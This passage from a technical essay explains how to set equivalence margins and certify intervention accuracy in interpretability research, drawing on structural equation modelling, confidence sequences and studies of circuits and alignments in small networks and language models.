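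In the two-trait questionnaire, for example, the model wrongly treats the traits as unrelated, and its population RMSEA is 0.080 with good items but only 0.042 with poor ones. With a margin of 0.05 and 5,000 people, the equivalence test would almost never accept the model with good items, but would accept it about 95 percent of the time with poor ones. With poor items, a larger sample would make the test even more likely to accept the wrong model.

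The adjusted cutoffs don't help here either. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* points out that they account only for sample size and degrees of freedom, not for how well the items measure the traits.

One remedy is to scale the margin to measurement quality. For SRMR, Beribisky tested a margin of 0.10 multiplied by the average share of an item's variance that the factors explain. In the two-trait example, this share is 0.64 for the good items and 0.16 for the poor ones, so the margins are 0.064 and 0.016. The model's SRMR is 0.216 with the good items and 0.054 with the poor ones, each about 3.4 times its margin. The poor questionnaire passed under the old cutoff of 0.08, but both questionnaires would fail under the scaled margin in a large enough sample.

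Researchers can also set the margin on the errors themselves. Pornprasertmanit, Sriutaisuk and colleagues do this in *Equivalence testing of expected parameter changes*, a paper still in preparation. They estimate the value that each omitted loading or correlation would take if the model included it, then test whether that value is smaller than the smallest one that would matter. In their example of a model of ten reading tests, with the sample size set at 4,000, they chose margins of 0.40 for an omitted loading and 0.10 for an omitted correlation between two tests' residuals.

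The model's CFI of 0.970 and SRMR of 0.041 both met the usual cutoffs. Its RMSEA was 0.078, with an upper bound of 0.083, so even with 4,000 cases a researcher could not claim that the RMSEA was below 0.08. Of the 52 omitted parameters, 35 were clearly smaller than their margins, ten were undecided and seven were clearly larger, so the model failed. For the two-trait questionnaire, the estimate of the omitted correlation would be about 0.50 whether the items were good or poor, but it would be less precise with poor items.

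With this method, one omission can inflate the estimates for others. In the reading model, an error three quarters the size of its margin could push the estimate for another parameter past that parameter's margin. Pornprasertmanit and colleagues added the largest missing correlation, which removed this problem and reduced the number of substantial errors from seven to four.

A margin on overall intervention accuracy can be just as misleading as one on RMSEA. If only one swap in 20 should change the output, a network that ignores the swapped location will score about 95 percent. With enough swaps, an equivalence test will confirm with high confidence that this score is within 10 points of the ceiling. In non-inferiority drug trials, the margin has to be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. Likewise, the margin for a network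 has to be smaller than the gap between the ceiling and the score it would get if the swaps had no effect. The simplest solution is usually to set the margin on the swaps that should change the output, where a network that ignores the swapped location scores close to zero.

### How to choose a margin

Jiang and colleagues admit that any margin is to some extent arbitrary, but an equivalence test requires one. Researchers can base it on the consequences of a wrong claim, on the decision that depends on the claim, or on convention. How well each basis works depends on the purpose of the claim.

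In one invented example, a laboratory wants to use a proposed algorithm to predict the results of interventions without running the network. In another, a bank wants to let a network approve payments without human review, on the grounds that the network approves a payment only if an internal variable records that the account is verified.

The laboratory can work out its margin from costs. Suppose running an intervention costs $0.20 and acting on a wrong prediction costs $2. Using the algorithm's prediction instead of running the intervention saves money if fewer than one prediction in ten is wrong, because 0.10 × $2 = $0.20. The laboratory therefore needs accuracy above 90 percent, a margin of 10 points, on the mix of interventions it plans to predict.

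The bank most needs to avoid approving payments from unverified accounts. Suppose 1 percent of requests come from such accounts and the bank can tolerate one wrongful approval in 10,000 requests. The network may then wrongly approve at most 1 percent of the requests from unverified accounts. The margin should therefore be one percentage point and apply only to swaps that change the variable from "verified" to "unverified". To pass, the network would need to complete about 300 such swaps without a failure.

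Even then, the bank has to assume that the network fails as often on real requests as on swaps. That is a strong assumption, particularly if fraudsters look for inputs on which the network fails, so the bank would also need to search for the worst cases.

Often nobody can quantify the harm from an error, but the margin can still be based on the decision that the test will inform. If the laboratory already has a rule of thumb that predicts 85 percent of interventions correctly, it has no reason to switch to an algorithm that does worse, so its margin is at most 15 percentage points. The bank's managers can say before the test what failure rate would make them keep human review, and that rate, perhaps 0.5 percent, is their margin. If they would drop human review whatever the result, the test has no bearing on their decision.

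SEM researchers can reason the same way. According to *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, a slightly misspecified model can still be useful for comparing group averages, but diagnosing individuals requires a higher standard.

Setting the margin by convention works best when people who know the consequences of errors have agreed on a value before seeing any results, as drug regulators have. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement. A laboratory that doesn't yet know how much harm its errors would do could reasonably start with the 90 percent that some papers use and report the lower bound, so that others can apply stricter margins. The bank should not do this, because in most of the papers that use 90 percent, getting one prediction in ten wrong would have done little harm.

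Researchers also have to decide where the margin starts. If a network gets 97 percent of ordinary inputs right, the ceiling on intervention accuracy is about 97 percent, so a margin of one point below 100 would probably be impossible to meet. The laboratory could measure from 97 percent if it only wants to know how well the algorithm explains the network. The bank has to measure from 100 percent, because a wrongful approval does the same damage whether the algorithm is wrong or the network has made a mistake.

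## Certifying an intervention accuracy from a finite sample

Choosing a margin sets the accuracy a network has to exceed, but researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. Suppose the claim requires a true accuracy above 95 percent, and the network matches the algorithm in 960 of 1,000 swaps. The observed accuracy of 96 percent is not quite enough, because a network with a true accuracy of exactly 95 percent would get 960 or more matches about 8 percent of the time, and the usual cutoff is 5 percent.

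Certifying an accuracy means showing that the true accuracy is above a chosen threshold, using a method that rarely supports a false claim. The number of swaps needed depends on how close the true accuracy is to the threshold, whether the researcher checks the score during the test, how they pair the inputs, and how many alignments they tried.

### Exact bounds for matches and failures

If each swap either matches or fails and the swaps are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the accuracy p at which

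P(at least x matches in n swaps) = 0.05

For 960 matches in 1,000, p is about 0.948, just under the required 0.95. Two more matches would have raised it to just over 0.95.

If no swap fails, the formula is simpler. To support an accuracy of R with confidence C, a researcher needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

swaps. Quality Digest calls this the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. The table extends it to tests with one or two failures, at 95 percent confidence:

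| Failures allowed | Swaps needed for 0.90 | For 0.95 | For 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The bank from the previous section needs to support an intervention accuracy of 0.99. If it expects an occasional failure, it should plan for 473 or 628 swaps from the start instead of 299.

### Why Hoeffding's formula asks for more

Some scores are not simply matches or failures. A researcher might measure how much of a network's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size for the average of any score with known limits. For a score from 0 to 1, it is

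n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the permitted chance of error and ε is the half-width of the interval. With 95 percent confidence and a half-width of 0.01, this comes to ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 interventions.

This is far more than most tests of intervention accuracy need. The formula uses only the range of the score, so it must hold even when the variance is at its maximum of 0.25, with half the scores 0 and half 1. At an accuracy of 0.96, the variance is 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.038, so the observed accuracy varies much less from sample to sample. An exact binomial interval would reach the same half-width with about 1,600 swaps.

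For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only match or failure, variance-adaptive bounds allow a similar reduction in sample size by estimating from the data how much the scores vary. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) found their adaptive bounds much tighter than Hoeffding's.

### Stopping at a favorable moment

Suppose a researcher wants to support an accuracy of 0.95 and plans to run 59 swaps, none of which may fail. One swap fails, so they move to the next row of the table and continue to 93. If another fails, they continue to 124. Each row is correct by itself, but a network with a true accuracy of exactly 0.95 has three chances to pass. It would pass 4.8 percent of the time with the first row alone, 7.5 percent with one extra chance and 9.3 percent with two.

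An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size before seeing any data. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls choosing the size by peeking at the data a well-known form of p-hacking. Medical statisticians studied this problem decades ago. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times without adjustment can raise a 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent.

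One solution is to plan the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. In McPherson's example, a threshold of 1.07 percent at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. Swaps on small networks take little compute, so interpretability researchers can often use a simpler method, which is to choose a generous number of swaps, run them all, and calculate the bound once.

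### Bounds that survive repeated checking

Stopping early is more useful when each intervention takes a lot of compute. A confidence sequence lets a researcher stop for any reason, including that the result looks good, and still have a valid interval. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95 percent chance that *all* of them contain the true value. Ordinary intervals each have a 95 percent chance separately, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows each time the researcher checks.

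The intervals have to be wider to allow this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, kept them to less than double the width of ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. We can compare the lower bounds that several methods give for 960 matches in 1,000, all one-sided at 95 percent:

| Method | Lower bound | Allows repeated checking |
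|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.948 | No |
| Hoeffding | 0.921 | No |
| Confidence sequence for matches and failures | 0.932 | Yes |
| Confidence sequence based on Hoeffding | 0.867 | Yes |

The choice of method matters more here than whether the researcher checks the results before sampling ends. A well-chosen confidence sequence gives a higher bound than the ordinary Hoeffding interval, even though it lets the researcher check any number of times.

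Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build their sequences from imaginary bets. In a test of whether the true accuracy could be as low as 0.90, a gambler starts with $1 and bets before each swap that it will succeed. If each success multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55, the bet is fair when the accuracy is 0.90, because 0.90 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching $20, however long they play. So the researcher can rule out 0.90 if the money reaches $20, no matter when they check.

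With these stakes, 62 successes in a row are enough, compared with 29 for the exact test with a fixed sample size. Each failure takes about 12 additional successes to offset. In practice, the gambler adjusts the stake as results come in, so the method adapts to the variance.

### Asiaee's procedure

In July 2026, Asiaee turned these tools into a procedure for interpretability experiments:

1. State the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score. The certificate will apply only to these.
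2. Choose the accuracy to certify, the permitted chance of error and the largest number of interventions to run.
3. Draw an input and an intervention at random, run both models, and record the score.
4. Update the confidence sequence.
5. Stop and certify the claim if the lower bound has reached the chosen accuracy. Otherwise continue until the budget runs out, and then report that the claim is not certified.

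Asiaee tried this on the reduced digit-recognition networks described earlier, with a budget of 10,000 swaps. With severe swaps, which replace each unit with probability 0.5, no reduced network could be certified at 0.90. With mild swaps, at a probability of 0.1, several could:

| Reduced network | Estimated accuracy | Swaps to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Swaps to certify 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
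| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging, 256 units | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random pruning, 256 units | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Merging, 64 units | 0.929 | Not certified | 1,813 |
| Variance-based pruning, 128 units | 0.917 | Not certified | 4,725 |

Certifying an accuracy of 0.95 for the first network took 252 swaps with the betting method and 6,888 with Hoeffding's inequality. Even comparing the full network with itself, where no swap can fail, took 64 swaps to certify 0.90 with betting, so the first network needed as few swaps as that method allows.

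Asiaee tested GPT-2 circuits for choosing the right one of two names, scoring each circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right name it recovered. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered an average of 0.972. With the betting method, it took 102 interventions to certify an average of at least 0.90 and 357 to certify 0.95. With Hoeffding's bound, it took 1,875 to certify 0.90, and 2,000 were not enough to certify 0.95. A circuit of seven heads averaged 0.959. Because this is closer to 0.95, certifying 0.95 took 1,545 interventions even with the betting method.

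The procedure also helps compare methods. When both were tested on the same severe swaps, merging failed 3.3 percentage points less often than random pruning. The betting interval extended 1.6 points on either side, so the difference was probably real. Hoeffding's interval extended 6.7 points, which was too wide to rule out no difference.

To check the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 tests in which the researcher looked at the results after every ten swaps and stopped as soon as they ruled out a chosen value. The 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 percent of the tests.

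### Steering the test toward failures

A researcher who notices a few failures may want to test more swaps like them. But an average over deliberately difficult swaps would understate the accuracy on the original mix. Asiaee's solution is to draw most swaps from the original distribution and some from a distribution aimed at failures, then weight each result:

weight = original probability / probability actually used

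Suppose 70 percent of draws use the original distribution and 30 percent use the steered one. One swap has a probability of 0.01 under the original distribution and 0.10 under the steered one, so the researcher draws it with probability 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037. Its weight is 0.01 / 0.037, or about 0.27, so a failure on this swap counts as roughly a quarter of a failure. The weighted average estimates the accuracy on the original distribution. No weight can exceed 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, so a single result can't dominate the average. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the steered distribution, but must choose it before seeing the next result.

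The weighting keeps the estimate valid, but Asiaee's experiments don't show that steering reduces the number of swaps needed. In one task, showing that a network's accuracy was below 0.70 took a median of 88 swaps with random sampling, 118 with steering toward units with past failures, and 201 with a fixed form of steering. In another, certifying 0.90 for a network with an accuracy of about 0.92 took medians of 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 swaps, respectively. Each median comes from only five repetitions. Almost half of all random swaps failed in the first task, so there was little to gain by looking for failures. Steering would probably be more useful when failures are rare and concentrated in a few kinds of swap.

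### Pairs built from the same inputs

All these bounds assume that swaps are independent, or at least that each swap's result doesn't depend on earlier ones. Researchers can easily break this assumption by writing a few prompts and pairing each with all the others. The definition of intervention accuracy that Li and colleagues use, for example, allows pairs to share inputs.

For example, 32 prompts make 992 ordered pairs of different prompts. Suppose 4 percent of all possible prompts are faulty, and a swap fails whenever either prompt is faulty. The true accuracy is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent. But about 27 percent of the time, a sample of 32 prompts will contain no faulty ones, so all 992 swaps will succeed. A researcher who treats the swaps as independent will then report a lower bound of 99.7 percent on the accuracy.

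Social scientists have the same difficulty with data on pairs, such as trade between countries. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) studies a variance estimate that allows any two pairs with a member in common to be correlated. This estimate is useful when there are many inputs and some failures. It would not help in the example with 32 prompts, which has no failures and therefore no variation to measure.

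The safest method is to draw two new inputs for every swap. With only 32 prompts, the researcher can form 16 pairs that share no prompts. If all 16 swaps succeed, they support an accuracy of only about 83 percent, but this figure is fairer than one based on pairs that reuse prompts.

Sometimes the claim concerns only a fixed set of inputs. The conjunction network has four possible inputs, so running all 32 swaps gives its exact accuracy. A researcher can do the same with 32 prompts if the claim is limited to those prompts.

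### The best of many alignments

The highest score among many candidates is usually partly luck. He and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false claim. Using GPT-2 and the five similar models described earlier, they set a threshold half a percentage point above the true accuracy of the best set of attention heads, so any claim that a set met the threshold was false. They then tested every candidate set on the same prompts and accepted the claim if any set scored above the threshold. They accepted a false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

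If the researcher lists the candidates beforehand, a simple correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05 percent instead of 5 percent, and the number of swaps that must all succeed to support an accuracy of 0.99 rises from 299 to 757. With 1,000 candidates, it is 986. The required number of swaps grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

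This correction doesn't work for a learned alignment, because gradient descent chooses among infinitely many rotations. The researcher should instead finish the search, freeze the alignment, and test it on new pairs. A single frozen alignment needs no correction, however many others the search tried. But if it fails the test and the researcher trains another, the second needs its own new pairs and a share of the permitted error.

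He and colleagues have a rule for dividing the error when the number of candidates isn't known in advance. The jth candidate gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of it, so the first gets half, the second a sixth, and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than one. Only swaps run after a candidate is proposed count as evidence for it, so the search can use any method and any earlier data. In the betting example, the third candidate would require $1 to grow to $240 instead of $20.

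### Close calls and the inverse square

Asiaee's results show that an accuracy near the bar is expensive to certify. In November 2026, He and colleagues worked out how expensive for claims about circuit size, which depend on the bar as well as on the model. Such a claim has the form "some set of at most k components has an intervention accuracy above the bar". Its cost depends on the gap between the bar and the best set's accuracy. For small gaps, the least a valid test needs on average is about

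2τ(1 − τ) · ln(1/α) / gap²

interventions, where τ is the bar and α the permitted chance of error.

Random error in an observed percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of swaps. To detect a gap half as large, the researcher has to halve the random error, and that takes four times as many swaps. He and colleagues confirmed this with simulated tests of a small recurrent network, using a bar of 0.90:

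| Best set's distance above the bar | Theoretical minimum | Median interventions used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

In one of the GPT-2-style models, the best pair of heads had an accuracy of 0.963, and certifying that two heads were enough at a threshold of 0.90 took a median of 528 interventions. In GPT-2 itself, the best set of three heads had an accuracy of 0.905, and certifying that three were enough took about 94,000. A researcher with a result that close to the threshold will often do better to report the lower bound on accuracy than to run enough interventions to decide whether it passes.

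It takes more testing to show that no smaller circuit would do. A researcher can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that passes, but has to rule out every pair to show that two are not enough.

### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on naming the right person, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads, estimated their accuracy on a pilot sample, and recorded each claim with a prediction of how many interventions testing it would take. Every intervention in the test itself used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

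Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. On a further sample of prompts, every certified set again scored above its accuracy threshold. The other three claims all had a threshold of 0.98 and remained uncertified after the full budget of 200,000 interventions, with observed accuracies between 0.980 and 0.981.

The success rate is little guide to how often claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot had already supported. Their predictions of how much testing each claim would need are more impressive. The predicted ranges were meant to contain the actual amount 80 percent of the time, and they did so for 89 percent of the certified claims. A researcher can therefore use a small pilot to judge whether testing a claim is feasible before starting the main test.

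They also certified all 118 of their claims that no smaller set was enough. Ruling out each individual head at a threshold of 0.90 took at most 2,560 interventions per model and task, while ruling out every pair of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact circuit size.

These certificates cover the prompts that the researchers' templates can produce. The task of naming the right person used 12 templates, filled with different names, places and objects. New names make the pairs independent, but the result may not hold for sentences with a different structure.

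### A correct certificate for an empty score

He and colleagues also tested whether removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests. Using 120 interventions on the smallest model, they certified an accuracy above 90 percent, where accuracy is the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse after the removal. But this model refused only 6 percent of harmful requests to begin with, so its accuracy would have been 94 percent without removing anything. They acknowledge that we learn little about the model from this result. The certificate is still correct, because it is only about the accuracy.

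Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from showing that the proposed explanation captures the causal structure. More interventions can make the estimate more reliable, but they can't correct a poor choice of score, baseline or alignment.

Some certificates also assume that the right explanation is among the candidates. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a method for intervening until all the remaining candidate models agree. They then also agree with the true system, provided it was among the candidates. Otherwise, only separate validation can reveal the mistake.

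This kind of validation can only detect errors that change the score. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignments on randomly initialized language models and reached 100 percent intervention accuracy. With 299 new swaps that used the same names, a researcher could probably certify that such an alignment's accuracy is above 0.99, even though the model had never learned the task.

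## Finding where an algorithm fails and which rivals fit as well

A certificate guarantees only an average, and two networks with the same average can warrant different conclusions. Suppose the bank from the earlier example tests two payment networks for the variable that records whether an account is verified, and both match the proposed algorithm in 95 percent of swaps. In network A, failures occur with every kind of account, and rewording a request often removes a failure. In network B, every swap whose source is a joint account fails, and all other swaps succeed.

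The algorithm probably describes network A fairly well, with some noise in the location that carries the variable. It describes network B exactly for accounts with one owner, but is useless for joint accounts. Network B probably handles joint accounts somewhere else, so the algorithm needs another variable for the type of account. A bank with no joint accounts could rely on the algorithm more for network B than for network A.

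Failures that look scattered may still be systematic. Network B's failures would look scattered to a researcher who didn't think to sort the accounts by ownership. Reporting accuracy for groups named in advance helps only if they are the right groups.

### Finding groups from the failures

Li and colleagues' method finds the groups from the swaps themselves. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the algorithm. They then swap in both directions between every pair of inputs, and join the two in a graph if the network matches the algorithm both times. They would join every pair if the algorithm and alignment were perfect.

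Next they look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are joined. Requiring 100 percent would let a single failed swap break up a good group. Finding the largest such group is generally too slow, so they use a shortcut. They start from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and keep adding whichever input leaves the group most densely joined, until any further addition would bring it below 98 percent. They keep the largest of the ten results and can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

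Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The classifier can use labels people understand, such as the truth of each condition in a formula, or features extracted from the network's activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, the groups probably reflect a real difference rather than an accident of the sample. The features it relies on help describe that difference.

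The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs. For 512 prompts, the graph takes about 262,000 swaps.

### A missing variable behind a score of 0.78

Li and colleagues demonstrated their method on the logic task from the first section, where an alignment scored about 0.78. GPT-2 reads six symbols and evaluates a formula with three conditions, P, Q and R. P holds if the third and fifth symbols differ, Q if the first and sixth differ, and R if the second and fourth are the same. The answer is True if P and Q both hold, or if R holds. Each condition holds about half the time.

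We can work out what the test would score if the location hypothesized to carry the final answer really carried only R. After a swap, the algorithm would predict the source's answer, but the network would combine the source's R with the base's P and Q.

If R holds in the source, both give True. If it doesn't, the algorithm's prediction depends on whether P and Q both hold in the source, while the network's output depends on whether they both hold in the base. P and Q both hold in a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs differ on this with a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. That gives four cases:

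| R in the source | "P and Q" in base and source | Share of swaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Same | 5/16 | Match |
| True | Different | 3/16 | Match |
| False | Same | 5/16 | Match |
| False | Different | 3/16 | Failure |

The expected accuracy is 13/16, or 0.8125. The measured 0.78 is a little lower, perhaps because the learned alignment is imperfect. More importantly, every failure should come from a swap between an input where P and Q both hold and one where they don't both hold. Accuracy should be 50 percent on these swaps and 100 percent on all others.

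Li and colleagues found this pattern. Their method split the inputs into one group where "P and Q" was always false and another where it was always true. Accuracy was high within each group and low between them. Classifiers based on the three conditions mostly gave the same results on new inputs as classifiers based on the network's features.

If the location did carry the final answer but 18.75 percent of swaps failed by chance, the average would still be 0.8125. But in a sample of 500 inputs, the largest group that meets the 98 percent standard would have roughly 25 members, compared with about 375 if the location carries only R.

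Li and colleagues also used the groups to revise the algorithm, adding "P and Q" as a separate variable. They then found a location that carries this variable almost perfectly and an earlier one that carries it only partly. When they applied the method to the earlier location, the resulting groups differed on P. In two rounds, they went from a hypothesis about the final answer alone to the complete formula.

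### Groups that succeed for an empty reason

High accuracy within a group can be as uninformative as high accuracy overall. When P and Q both hold, the answer is True whatever R is, so no swap within that group should change the output, and a location that did nothing would score 100 percent. Only accuracy in the other group, where the answer depends on R, is evidence about what the location carries.

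The same problem affects one of Li and colleagues' tests on larger models. They looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a part of the activations that carries the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other facts. The alignment's accuracy on new examples was only 14.3 percent, and about 10 percent of pairs were joined. The method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment preserves a few coarse language clusters but not language in general. They may be right, but an alignment that did nothing would also produce a group for each common language, because swapping one English-speaking city for another should not change the answer to a question about language.

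Their test of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is more convincing. The model read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of the relevant sentence to find the answer. Only 24 percent of pairs were joined, but the method found a good group, mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one. Most swaps inside this group should change the answer, because they involve two different positions.

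Researchers had already found by hand that the hypothesis fails for sentences in the middle, so this test mainly confirms that the method can find a known boundary. On new prompts, a classifier using only position picked out a group with an accuracy of 90 percent. A classifier using the model's internal features reached 98 percent, so the boundary probably depends on more than position.

### Judging each possible error in a structural equation model

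SEM researchers can also look for where a model fails. Besides checking residual correlations, they can use the modification index, which estimates how much χ² would fall if the model included one more loading, effect or correlation. The expected parameter change (EPC) estimates how large that added parameter would be. *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* recommends this kind of inspection no matter how good the overall fit indices are.

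Overall fit can hide an error that reverses a study's conclusion. In *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, Saris, Satorra and van der Veld (2009) give an example in which one variable has no effect on another, but unmeasured influences on the two are correlated at 0.2. A model that leaves out this correlation gives an estimated effect of about 0.2, although the true effect is zero. With 400 cases, that model would pass the χ² test and all the fit indices they checked.

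Saris and colleagues propose judging each possible error separately. The researcher first states the smallest error that would matter, δ. They suggest 0.1 for effects and for correlations between errors, and 0.4 for loadings, but call these values rather arbitrary. The next step is to calculate the power of the test, which is the chance that it would detect an error of that size. Since

modification index = (EPC / standard error)²

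the researcher can get the standard error, and from it the power, from two numbers that most SEM software already prints. The verdict depends on both the test and its power:

| | Low power to detect δ | High power to detect δ |
|---|---|---|
| Modification index significant | There is an error | Judge by the size of the EPC |
| Modification index not significant | Cannot tell | No error that matters |

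Suppose the EPC is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.112. The modification index is about 0.8, well below the 3.84 needed for significance, so many researchers would conclude that nothing is missing. But the test had only about a 15 percent chance of detecting an error of 0.1, so the right verdict is "cannot tell". Saris and colleagues consider such a result in the example above, where the true value is 0.2.

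They also applied the method to data on the school careers of 383 Dutch pupils. After revision, the model had a χ² of 3.88 with 5 degrees of freedom and a CFI of 1.0, so every overall measure of fit was excellent. Yet for several omitted effects, the power was too low to tell whether leaving them out was a mistake. Sociometric Research Foundation's *Jrule, a Procedure and Program to detect Misspecifications* describes software that automates these checks.

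The top left cell of the table warrants some caution, because when many tests are run, a few will be significant by chance. Significant estimates from tests with low power also tend to be too large.

The same reasoning applies to intervention accuracy. Suppose the bank considers a failure rate of 5 percent serious. If four of ten swaps from joint accounts fail, the bank has a serious problem, even with so few swaps. If none of the ten fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, so the bank cannot rule out a serious problem. If 50 of 10,000 swaps from single-owner accounts fail, the algorithm does fail on those accounts, but too rarely to matter to the bank.

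### Repairing a model with the data that test it

A revised model may fit only the noise in the data that prompted the revision, so it needs a test on new data. *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) reviewed 72 articles from four journals of personality and social psychology. In 28 of them, researchers modified their original model, apparently relying on the data alone in 23 cases. Only two of the 28 articles tested the modified model on separate data. In another case, researchers started with 80 free estimates and added 37 correlations between measurement errors, after which the χ² test no longer rejected the model.

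Grouping inputs carries the same risk. The search selects inputs on which the swaps worked, so high accuracy inside the group is partly guaranteed. Each new variable also gives the researcher another chance to fit the failures in one sample. The classifier is a good safeguard because it selects inputs before anyone knows whether their swaps succeed. A researcher should report accuracy on the new inputs it selects and retest any repaired algorithm on new pairs.

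New data can't always show which repair is right. In Saris and colleagues' example, adding either the correlation between the unmeasured influences or a direct effect from another variable in the model makes the model fit perfectly. The two repairs imply different causes, but no amount of data of the same kind could distinguish them.

### Models that fit identically

SEM researchers call two models equivalent if they fit every dataset equally well. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between A and B and 0.6 between B and C. If A affects B and B affects C, the model implies a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 between A and C. If B affects both A and C, the implied correlation is also 0.30. Every fit index will be the same for both models, whatever the data.

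An experiment could distinguish these models. Changing A would change C if A affects B, but not if B is the common cause of A and C. SEM researchers usually work with surveys and records, so they can rarely run such an experiment.

Breckler gives an example from research on attitudes, a published model in which people's feelings and beliefs about something affect their behavior. A model in which behavior shapes feelings and beliefs fits the data just as well, and the established self-perception theory supports it. Breckler counts at least 26 models equivalent to the published one. Each of the three links between feelings, beliefs and behavior can run in either direction or be a plain correlation, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, including the published model. Only one of the 72 articles mentioned a specific equivalent model.

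Equivalent models may give different individual estimates, which is sometimes a reason to prefer one. Equivalence between two models isn't always obvious, and Bentler and Satorra developed a procedure for checking it.

### How many algorithms fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by intervening, using networks small enough to search almost completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is True if exactly one of two inputs is True.

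They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they proposed just two candidate algorithms and searched for alignments with 100 percent intervention accuracy. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. Second, they looked for parts of the network that compute the right answers on their own, then labeled each unit with a logical operation consistent with its activations. This produced 85 circuits with an average of about 536 valid labelings each, or more than 45,000 explanations.

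They then repeated the search on many networks. With three units per hidden layer, the average network had 2.7 algorithms with a perfect score and about ten perfect alignments in total. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one.

Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. They also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation.

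The counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one network, four of 56 possible formulas had perfect alignments. One used the variables "A or B" and "not both A and B". Another used "neither A nor B" and "both A and B", which are the same variables with True and False exchanged. The variables aligned with the same units in both formulas, so most people would call them one algorithm.

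These tasks also made it unusually easy for a false algorithm to pass by accident. Two True-or-False inputs have only four possible combinations, so a false algorithm could fail on only 16 pairs of combinations. The test also swapped only one variable at a time. Swapping two at once, from different sources, might have eliminated some of the candidates.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. That result is about circuits, not intervention accuracy, so the evidence about larger networks is limited. Still, the results from small networks show that a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out a rival that scores just as well.

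A researcher who claims that a network implements one algorithm and not another needs evidence against the other. Some philosophers would not see equally good rivals as a problem if an explanation is only meant to predict or control the network, because several explanations can do that equally well.

### Choosing swaps on which rivals disagree

The most direct evidence comes from swaps where the two algorithms predict different outputs. The researcher can find these swaps by running just the two algorithms, before using the network.

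Suppose one algorithm for adding three numbers starts with x + y, its rival starts with y + z, and the intermediate sum is hypothesized to be at the same location in both cases. The first section used a swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3). If the location holds x + y, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds y + z, the output should be 1 + 11, which is also 12. That swap can detect several other errors, but it cannot distinguish these two algorithms.

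The two algorithms predict the same result because x and z both differ by 3 between the two inputs. If we change the source to (4, 5, 9), the algorithm that starts with x + y still predicts 12, but its rival predicts 15. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, the predictions match in about 7 percent of swaps, so most random swaps would distinguish the two algorithms.

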